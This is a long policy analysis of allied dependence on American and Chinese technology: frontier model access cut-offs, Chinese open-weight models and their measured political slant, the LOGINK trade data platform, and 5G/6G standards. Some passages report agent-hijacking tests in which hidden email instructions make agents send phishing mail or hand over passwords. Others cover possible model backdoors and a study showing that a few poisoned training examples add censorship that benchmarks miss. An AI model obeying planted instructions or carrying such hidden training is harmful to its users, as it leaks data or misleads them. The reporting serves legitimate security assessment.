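Mythos is a better test of allied access than Fable because no foreign government could simply buy it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April. On June 2, it added about 150 more, which would have to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in early June, and the two began negotiating how to keep the access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The order interrupted the negotiations within days. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA had only just started testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic granted access, and that it did not have the newer version, 5.1. The order accounts for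 less than three weeks of the delay, so most of it must have had other causes, including the negotiations.

A three-month delay matters a lot when attackers may have a newer model by the end of it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that frontier models help defenders only if access is reliable and uninterrupted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models in June weakened allies' cyber capabilities, though it is hard to know by how much because few had Mythos 5 to begin with.

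Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos 5 on August 21, announcing that customers of its Claude Security product could use the model and that partners' defence tools would soon include it (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

The US government now has a say in who gets such models early. Under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with federal officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An allied agency that wants early access has to satisfy both an American company and the US government. This lets Washington grant or withhold early access to the most capable hacking models, even if it never sends another letter like the one in June.

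### Loss without coercion

Of the cases so far, this one most directly supports the claim that an AI lead brings control. An American company had a better model than its foreign competitors, foreigners used it through servers the company controlled, and the US government could give the company orders. The model's unusual ability was also the government's reason for acting. This power depended on a lead in AI, whereas China's control over magnets and America's control over chipmaking tools would exist without one.

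Yet Washington made no demands of its allies, and they conceded nothing to get Fable 5 back. Reiners therefore considers the European fear of a "kill switch" overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security report, and argues that a White House trying to coerce its allies would have better options than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. American customers also lost the model, which gave the government a strong reason to end the ban quickly. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

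That protection may be weaker next time. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. An order like this gives AI companies good reason to build a system that can, and Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to identify the foreign nationals among their own users. Once a provider can sort people by nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. Domestic pressure to restore service would then be much weaker.

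The case also seems milder than it might have been because few organisations can come to depend on a model in three days, although software that automatically switched to the newest model could have failed. Most users could go back to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor, and an open-weight model on a ministry's own machines would have kept working. A ban on a model that had run a tax office for two years would be a harder test of whether allies can find a substitute in time.

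### The prosecutor's email

A smaller case began in February 2025, when the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's account is narrower. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan lost his access and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process. It has not made clear whether the company or the court made the final decision to cut him off. This may matter less than it seems, because American sanctions forbid American companies from serving the person named, and the court had a strong reason to cooperate if it wanted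 to keep its other accounts.

Unlike the foreign users of Fable 5, Khan was the target, and the legal basis was firmer because sanctions can already cover services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, apply to some cloud-based services. The French AI and Digital Council cites an earlier case from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. So Washington could cut off a person, an organisation or a whole country from American software years before it tried to do the same with a frontier model.

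In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public body.

### The larger dependence

Few allied institutions could follow the court quickly. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market. European companies had about 15 percent, down from 29 percent in 2017, and the largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had about 2 percent each. Britain's competition regulator found the same month that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of customer spending on basic cloud infrastructure.

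Market share overstates the danger in one respect, because many of the data centres are in Europe and hold data under European law. But the companies that run them must still obey American sanctions and export orders. Microsoft promised European customers in April 2025 that it would fight any order to suspend its cloud services there, including in court. Anthropic disagreed with the June 2026 order but still switched off its models the same night. A lawsuit helps a customer only if a judge suspends the order before it takes effect.

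The French council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of office software and cloud hosting is unlikely. American companies would lose some of their best markets after such an order, and every allied government would have the same argument for leaving American providers that Khan's case gave the court. Sanctions on one official or agency are easier to imagine because the provider would lose almost nothing.

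A broad cut-off would hurt allies far more than losing Fable 5 did. A programmer can often switch an application to another model in an afternoon, but moving a ministry's records, logins and payment systems to another cloud can take years. Those systems would remain under American control even if the world's best AI model were French.

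## Chinese models and trade data systems in democracies

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and many businesses in democracies already use them. An open-weight model running on a company's own machines would have kept working through the order that cut off Claude Fable 5. If the claim about information is right, that use of Chinese models should give Beijing some power to read, filter or interrupt what passes through those businesses. LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed logistics platform that collects data on ships and cargo, may be another source of that power.

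### Who uses Chinese models

The most recent figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven of the ten developers with the most-used open-weight models were Chinese, and that those seven accounted for 83 percent of open-weight use. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, among models of all kinds, the leading Chinese ones accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, or 53 percent.

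These shares don't represent the whole economy. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, which favours cheap ones. AI agents also raise token counts by sending the same files to a model again and again. In November, they accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21 percent of its requests. But OpenRouter can't count the use of models that companies download and run themselves.

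On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into a few of those companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures do not include this kind of use.

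There is less evidence from allied states. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded, cites a survey of 292 European AI users from early 2025. Of these, 87 percent were willing to use Chinese models, but that figure doesn't measure how many did. A European company can legally build a product on many of these models without naming them, so its customers may not know they are using one.

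The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Chinese models are not always cheaper. In September 2025, American government testers found that one closed American model cost 35 percent less to run than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. But companies can't download a closed model and adapt it freely, and no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

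### The House chairmen's remedy

The chairmen want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, find out where Chinese ones are running and share information about threats. They would punish developers who extract capabilities from American models, and work with allies on lasting rules. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Critics mainly compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which was cheap and spread through rural American telephone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. If Chinese models become widely used, removing them could likewise take years and cost the public billions, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

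The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model, which was embedded in a larger system, but that work doesn't require replacing equipment on cell towers. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, since developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. That is a good reason to support the chairmen's proposal to identify which models are in use. There is less reason to expect replacing them to cost as much as replacing Huawei equipment.

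*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quoted experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies. The warning about costs is hard to dispute as long as there is no American alternative.

### What the developer keeps after a download

If a Danish insurer downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and runs it on its own servers, Alibaba doesn't see the claims the model processes and can't switch the model off. The model is a file of numbers that can't send data anywhere by itself. An agent built on it could send data out if given internet access, but the insurer controls that access.

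If the insurer used DeepSeek's own app instead, its questions would go to a Chinese company. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* notes that Chinese intelligence law lets the state obtain data from companies based in China. This is a typical example of what Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". The company could also end the service. A third option is to run a Chinese model on an American cloud. The Chinese government would then see none of the insurer's data, but the insurer would again depend on a company that must obey the US government.

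A downloaded model still contains whatever its developer put into it, including any weaknesses. American officials fear hidden backdoors that would leak users' data, but *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) points out that nobody has produced solid evidence of this. Ordinary security flaws are much better documented. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested this in a simulated workplace. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the hijacked agents sent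 phishing emails or handed over passwords.

This looks more like poor engineering than sabotage, because a later Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could hijack that model. GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than closed American models when CAISI tailored the attacks to it.

A more worrying finding is that political details in a prompt can make a model's code less secure. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail to a non-political coding task, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50 percent more likely. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could cause this by accident, so the result doesn't prove intent, but an exile group using the model would face the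 same risk either way.

The developer also decides whether to release the next version, and on what terms. The House Homeland Security Committee says some recent Chinese licences require certain big businesses to agree individual terms with the developer. It also cites reports that the Chinese government has considered withholding the country's strongest models from foreigners. If it lost access to new versions, the Danish insurer could keep its old copy indefinitely, but missing the improvements would be a serious loss mainly in cybersecurity.

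Criminals also benefit because developers can't recall open-weight models after releasing them. In September 2026, an American laboratory reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Within weeks, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A country that banned every Chinese model from its own offices would still be exposed to such attacks.

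### Tests for slant

Whoever trains a model can influence what its users read, even after they download the model. Researchers have measured this influence in several ways, and their results seem to conflict because they asked different questions.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It tested for slant with 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in only 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones,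 compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* used a larger set of questions and found an even wider difference between languages. Kimi's answers agreed with 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, looked for slant in answers to questions that don't mention China. They turned 1,200 Taiwanese news stories into questions without names, dates or places, such as what happens to a society when companies cut jobs. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three versions, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, assessed the 7,200 answers.

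| Language of the question | Propaganda: R1 | Propaganda: o3-mini-high | Anti-American: R1 | Anti-American: o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

The American model also produced Chinese propaganda when asked in Chinese, presumably because it was trained on Chinese text. The language of the question therefore affected propaganda more than the model's nationality did. Only R1's answers showed hostility to the United States. An OpenAI model judged the answers of another OpenAI model, although one human annotator agreed with its judgments at least 93 percent of the time on small samples.

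R1 also censors direct questions in English. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but other models would answer. The researchers then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of those topics. It rarely refused outright. In 97 percent of the collected cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 81 percent of them in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

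*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested whether general caution about sensitive questions could explain censorship by Chinese models. It paired 32 prompts about China with Western equivalents, for example Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. For 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China and answered the Western one. An American model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, answered all 64 prompts.

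### What happens when the question is about an ally

The newest test is the most relevant to allied governments because it covers their countries. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then described China's peaceful development under the Communist Party's leadership.

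On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China displaced the country in question in 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic triggered the slant, whether or not the country was friendly to China. CEIAS attributes this to Chinese regulation. Before a public launch, a company must show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90 percent of a 2,000-question safety test, which includes political questions. A model that treats "human rights" as a dangerous phrase will do so whether the question is about Xinjiang or Estonia. On this account, much of the slant abroad is a by-product of China's domestic censorship, although Beijing may still welcome it.

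The models were stricter about Taiwan, giving heavily censored answers to 81 percent of the questions about it, even on harmless subjects. Qwen began its answer to a question about Taiwanese food by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS asked each question only once and used Claude to mark the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, where the companies that host them may add their own instructions. This may have affected its results, because *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that whether a model refuses can depend on who hosts it. The same paper found that refusals were rare in ordinary business use, with eight Chinese models refusing 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions, which were about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report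 quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

A foreign ministry that uses one of these models to summarize positions on Taiwan therefore has a serious problem, while Airbnb has hardly any. None of these tests measured whether readers changed their minds. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which five exchanges with an American chatbot moved undecided voters by 3.9 percentage points, so such an effect is plausible, but a government could exploit it only if people asked the model about politics.

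### Whether retraining removes it

Retraining removes refusals and stock answers fairly easily. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues tested the retrained model on their 10,030 prompts and found no censorship of the kinds they were looking for. In the same study, six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3 percent of the prompts.

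A test from July 2026 had a similar result with a newer model. The American company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models to businesses, though none are distilled from Chinese models.

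Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that developers outside China had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls "guidance". This includes choosing which facts to mention and presenting China's record favourably. Developers had often removed the models' refusals to answer but left this guidance in place.

The two sets of results are compatible. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a developer can collect examples and train the model not to refuse. A selective answer about religion or foreign policy looks like a normal answer, so a developer who doesn't know the party's vocabulary may never notice it. Naseh and colleagues' tests count refusals and stock answers, so they would miss much of what Colville's team looked for. But Colville's study is qualitative and doesn't show how common the remaining slant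 is.

Retraining can also add censorship to a model. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, and the resulting model censored 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so standard benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the censorship. An ally that wants to rely on a downloaded model has to test it on political questions in its own language, and again after each update.

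### LOGINK and data about trade

LOGINK involves a more traditional form of information power, because its operator receives other people's data. It began in 2007 as a Zhejiang provincial project and later came under China's Ministry of Transport, which offers it for free. Ports, shipping companies and freight agents use it to exchange records. Depending on what they supply, the platform can show when a ship arrived, whether a container has left the dock and who is moving which goods.

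Japanese and South Korean ports were the first foreign partners, through a network that China, Japan and South Korea set up in 2010 to share the status of ships and containers. Ports in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Europe made agreements later. In a 2024 warning to the shipping industry, the US Maritime Administration counted at least 24 ports worldwide with such agreements. An agreement doesn't mean a port shares all its data. Some of this information is also available elsewhere, since large ships broadcast their positions.

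In 2022, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that LOGINK could help Beijing find weak points in supply chains and track American military cargo on commercial ships. Congress has since barred ports that take certain federal grants from using the platform, and restricted military contracts with companies that supply it with data. The European Parliament raised concerns about LOGINK in a non-binding resolution on ports in January 2024. The American warnings were about what China could do with the data, and didn't document any misuse.

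AI could make these records more useful by connecting them. The same company may appear under several spellings in different ports, and cargo descriptions are often vague. A language model can match the names, read documents in many languages and guess at missing details. An analyst could then estimate how often a Korean motor factory receives magnets, from whom, and how long it could run if a shipment didn't arrive. Applications for China's rare earth licences already contain some of the information these records lack.

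A good open-weight model could do most of this work, and China has plenty of those, so an American lead at the frontier would do little to protect allied ports. The data is harder to get than the model. An analyst can learn much less from a port that shares only arrival times than from one that also shares the names of the cargo's owners.

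## Telecoms and AI standards, from 5G to 6G

LOGINK's partner ports can exchange records only if they describe ships and containers in the same way. Such a shared format is a technical standard, an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. If leading in AI does bring control, the leading state should be able to write these standards and tie other countries to its suppliers for years. Mobile networks are the longest-running test of this, because Chinese companies were strong there well before the AI race.

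### One proposal's path into 5G

Mobile networks follow specifications from 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, India, South Korea and Japan. *6G* (2024), a technical survey, reports that 3GPP has more than 850 member companies and other organisations.

Huawei's best-known success in 3GPP concerned channel coding, which adds bits to a message so a phone can reconstruct it when interference damages the signal. Huawei wanted 5G to use polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan published in 2008.

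1. In 2015, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issued the requirements for 5G. As *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) explains, the ITU leaves the detailed specifications to 3GPP.
2. Companies brought designs and test results to a 3GPP working group. In August 2016, they did not divide by nationality. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone supported Huawei's polar codes, while the Chinese companies ZTE and Xiaomi joined Qualcomm, Samsung and Nokia in backing an older method called LDPC.
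3. The group put off its decision until October and asked for more analysis, especially of LDPC. Ericsson, Orange, Sony and four others responded with 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), one of many papers at that meeting.
4. By November, when the group met at a casino resort in Reno, Nevada, Chinese companies had united behind polar codes. After a standoff that lasted into the early hours, the engineers gave each side something. LDPC would carry users' data, and polar codes would protect the control channel, which manages how that data moves, according to WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020).
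5. 3GPP completed Release 15, its first set of 5G specifications, in June 2018, as *3GPP Evolution from 5G to 6G* (2024) recounts.

Members can still propose changes after that. According to the Spec's *How the work gets done, and how to check it*, a member submits a change request form, the working group agrees to it, and the parent group approves it.

3GPP's groups look for consensus first. If they can't reach it, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. A large company may have many subsidiaries as members, but since February 2025 no more than 16 members from one corporate group can vote in a ballot (3GPP, 2025). Even with 16 votes, Huawei could block a proposal alone only if members cast 55 votes or fewer in total.

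### Who votes and what binds

AI has its own standards committee, SC 42, which the international organisations ISO and IEC run together. It works quite differently from 3GPP, and the ITU differs from both.

| Body | Who decides | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Companies and other members | Nothing legally, but phones and networks must follow the specifications to work together |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
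| ITU, telecoms standards | Governments have the final say, though companies take part | Nothing, unless a country writes the standard into law |
| ITU, radio spectrum | Governments, at treaty conferences | The Radio Regulations, which are a treaty |

In SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, each participating country has one vote, so China's counts the same as Luxembourg's. A draft standard passes if two thirds of these countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. It is also hard to tell from the committee's posts whether any one country controls it, because an American institute runs the secretariat and the committee's first chair worked for Huawei.

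Voluntary standards can still affect trade. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to their own when they decide which products to admit. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that China can exploit this by pushing a domestic standard through the ITU, where the procedures are weak, and then requiring foreign companies to follow it in China as an "international" standard. An allied exporter could lose sales this way even if no other country used the standard.

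### Royalties, design and lock-in

The simplest reward for winning a standards debate is patent royalties. If a specification uses a patented method, everyone who makes a compatible product has to pay the patent's owner. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* notes that the basic patents on LDPC had expired, while those on polar codes were still in force, so the choice in Reno also affected who would collect royalties.

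In 2021, Huawei announced that it would charge phone makers at most $2.50 per 5G phone to use its patents, or 0.5 percent of the price of a $500 phone. If people in an allied country buy 10 million 5G phones in a year, Huawei can earn up to $25 million. The country can't avoid the fee by banning Huawei's base stations, because every maker's phones follow the same standard. But companies in 3GPP promise to license such patents on fair terms, so Beijing can't easily use them to cut anyone off, though Huawei still earns income from them.

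The design of a standard can also favour one supplier. If a specification matches what Huawei has already built, Huawei can sell at once while its competitors redesign their products. In the CNAS report *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) say this matters most in poorer countries, which often can't afford to adapt competing systems. The Reno compromise limited the advantage, since every 5G supplier had to implement both kinds of code.

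Operators become locked in to a supplier after installing its equipment. Early 5G networks relied on existing 4G equipment, and connecting one maker's 5G radios to another's 4G equipment was difficult. An operator that had bought Huawei for 4G therefore had a good reason to buy it again for 5G.

The cost of removing a supplier's equipment depends heavily on the equipment's age. Suppose an operator has 10,000 radio sites, each with €40,000 of equipment that lasts eight years. If a government orders the equipment out after three years, the operator loses five eighths of its value, or €250 million. After seven years, the loss is only €50 million. The operator would have to buy new equipment eventually anyway, so the full replacement price overstates the cost of a ban.

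Standards are similarly slow to change. When engineers met in Gothenburg in February 2026 to study channel coding for 6G, they started from LDPC and polar codes. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), a draft by a moderator from ZTE, collects the companies' views. Lenovo wanted 6G to reuse as much 5G hardware as possible, and Ericsson warned that supporting another code design could take up more space on chips. The bargain struck in Reno will probably shape networks well into the 2030s.

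### What allies decided about Huawei

Huawei led the world in patents and equipment as 5G spread. Patent analysts have usually put its share of declared 5G patents at around 15 percent, although companies declare their own patents and many may not be essential. Chilukuri and Scanlon put Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market at 31 percent, against 15 percent for Finland's Nokia, 13 percent for Sweden's Ericsson and 11 percent for ZTE. These figures include China's huge market, which Beijing largely reserved for Chinese companies. Goujon and colleagues write that Beijing reportedly told Chinese operators to buy at least 70 percent of their 4G equipment, and more than 90 percent of their 5G equipment, from Huawei and ZTE.

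In May 2019, the United States blacklisted Huawei. American officials also pressed allies to keep the company out of their 5G networks, warning that Beijing could use it for spying or sabotage. No American company made complete networks, so Washington mostly promoted Nokia and Ericsson. Allied governments reached very different decisions.

| Country | Decision |
|---|---|
| Australia | Banned Huawei and ZTE from 5G in 2018, before the main American campaign |
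| United Kingdom | Allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020, then in July ordered its removal from 5G by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | Banned both companies from 5G in October 2020 |
| Canada | Announced a ban on both in May 2022 |
| Germany | Agreed in July 2024 that operators would remove Chinese parts from core networks by the end of 2026 and replace key radio network software by the end of 2029 |
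| South Korea | Left the choice to operators, one of which uses Huawei |
| Spain | Still allows Huawei |

Britain changed its mind about Huawei after Washington used its foreign direct product rule in May 2020 to restrict the chips the company could buy. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the equipment Huawei would make without those chips. America's position in chipmaking tools thus changed an ally's decision about its telephone networks, which diplomacy had failed to do in January.

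China also punished at least one ally. After Sweden's ban, Ericsson's share of a large 5G contract with China Mobile fell from about 11 percent to 2 percent. By 2025, only 17 countries had completely banned Huawei or ZTE from 5G, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon.

### What removal cost and what remains

The British government estimated in 2020 that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The American rural programme, by comparison, received $5 billion.

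Much of Europe has spent less because it has moved slowly. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, says no European country has removed all its Chinese equipment at once. Operators have stopped buying it and replace the old equipment as it ages. The consultancy also disputes a higher estimate of removal costs from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association. Neither source is neutral, since operators have an interest in a high figure and Strand Consult favours removal. Their most important disagreement is probably over the age of the equipment.

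NTD's *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology* cites a Strand Consult estimate that, at the start of 2026, about 30 percent of the 5G equipment in European networks came from "high-risk suppliers", mostly Huawei. About 59 percent of Germany's 5G antennas were Chinese.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *How much of Chinese 5G technology is still used in Europe* gives comparable figures from the end of 2019, also from Strand Consult. Chinese suppliers then provided 57 percent of Germany's 4G radio equipment, 52 percent of Italy's and 25 percent of France's. In Belgium, where most EU institutions are based, the share was 100 percent. The German figures are for different network generations and may count slightly different things. Even so, six years of American pressure seem to have had little effect on Germany's use of Chinese equipment.

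On May 4, 2026, the European Commission recommended that member states keep Huawei and ZTE out of their connectivity infrastructure, as it had for 5G in 2020, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026). The Commission has also proposed a law that would make this advice binding and give operators less than five years to remove the companies' equipment. Strand Consult calculates that Germany, Italy and Spain have over 55 percent of the equipment that operators would have to replace.

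Germany and Spain have resisted a Huawei ban, according to *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels plans to ban Huawei gear*, a short summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. Germany prefers its own plan, and Spain points to contracts such as the one under which Huawei supplies part of Telefónica's 5G core network until 2030. That contract doesn't fit well with Strand Consult's statement that European operators already use trusted suppliers for the core, the part of the network that handles users' identities and directs their traffic. Both governments fear Chinese retaliation. They also argue that Nokia and Ericsson are already working at capacity, although worldwide sales of telecoms equipment fell in 2023 and 2024.

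Ericsson has gained less from the bans than might be expected. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, told analysts that replacing high-risk vendors in Europe was "not an opportunity" as things stood, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*. In early 2026, Huawei was still the world's largest supplier of radio network equipment, ahead of Ericsson and Nokia, according to the same blog's *Dell'Oro*.

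No allied government has published evidence that Beijing used Huawei equipment to shut down or degrade its network. The danger may still be real, since such power would be most useful in a war. Huawei's position shows that allies cannot replace a supplier quickly, which is the fifth step of the claim. It provides little evidence about whether Beijing would exploit that position, and none about AI.

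### Measuring influence in standards bodies

Most attempts to measure Chinese influence on standards count leadership positions or proposals. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that Huawei filed more than 5,000 contributions to standards bodies in 2022. Qualcomm, the most active American company, submitted fewer than 2,000 papers to 3GPP and held 120 leadership positions across standards bodies, about a quarter of Huawei's total.

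Sheehan and Feldgoise counted committees at ISO, which sets standards for products from sewing needles to self-driving cars. China took part in 465 technical committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, the third most of any country. It ran 69 secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016 and the sixth most, behind Germany, the United States, the UK, France and Japan. Four of those five countries are American allies, so by this measure allied states have a great deal of influence of their own.

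A large number of proposals may mean very little, though such counts get attention partly because they are easy to make. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international body, which encourages weak ones. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) argues that American security officials misused a 2019 count from NIST by treating more Chinese submissions as evidence of more Chinese influence.

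Counting only adopted proposals would be better, but it has problems too. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (2026) collected 212,406 change requests that 3GPP approved between 2008 and June 2025. Of those concerning security, 27 percent were "mirrors", which copy a change from one release of the specifications into another. A company could therefore get credit several times for one correction. A decision as important as the one in Reno might also count no more than a spelling change.

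In 2021, NIST invited comments on China's role in standards, and Sheehan and Feldgoise read the submissions of 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed but gave no example. The other 12 reported no undue influence. The sample is small, and companies with business in China may have kept quiet, but the answers agreed with what American standards engineers told the researchers in private.

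The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal, a practice that breaks the rules of standards bodies. CSET's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards* describes the coordination over 5G as an exception, made possible by a technical advantage that Chinese companies lack in most other fields. The polar code case supports this, because ZTE and Xiaomi initially backed the other side, and the Chinese companies won only half of what Huawei wanted even after they united.

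### "China Standards 2035" and "New IP"

American alarm about standards grew around two Chinese projects, one of which was "China Standards 2035", a research project that China's standards agency began in 2018. War on the Rocks' *The Measure of a Country* described the expected result as an "aggressive strategy" to lead international standardisation and expand China's political power.

According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the project recommended a stronger role for industry within a system that the state would still guide. The recommendations caused intense infighting in the Chinese bureaucracy, which never fully adopted them. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) report in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that the national strategy China published in October 2021 aimed to align 85 percent of Chinese standards with international ones. Chilukuri and Scanlon read the same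 strategy as aiming to lead global standard setting by 2035, with AI as a priority. The two readings are compatible, because a country that wants to follow international standards at home has good reason to try to write them.

The other project was "New IP", a 2019 proposal by Huawei and several Chinese partners for the ITU to develop new internet protocols, the rules computers use to send data to one another. Critics feared the design would make it easier for network operators, and the governments that oversee them, to track or disconnect individual users. European governments and the engineers who maintain the existing protocols objected, and the ITU did not pursue the proposal. Chinese companies later proposed some of the same ideas under other names.

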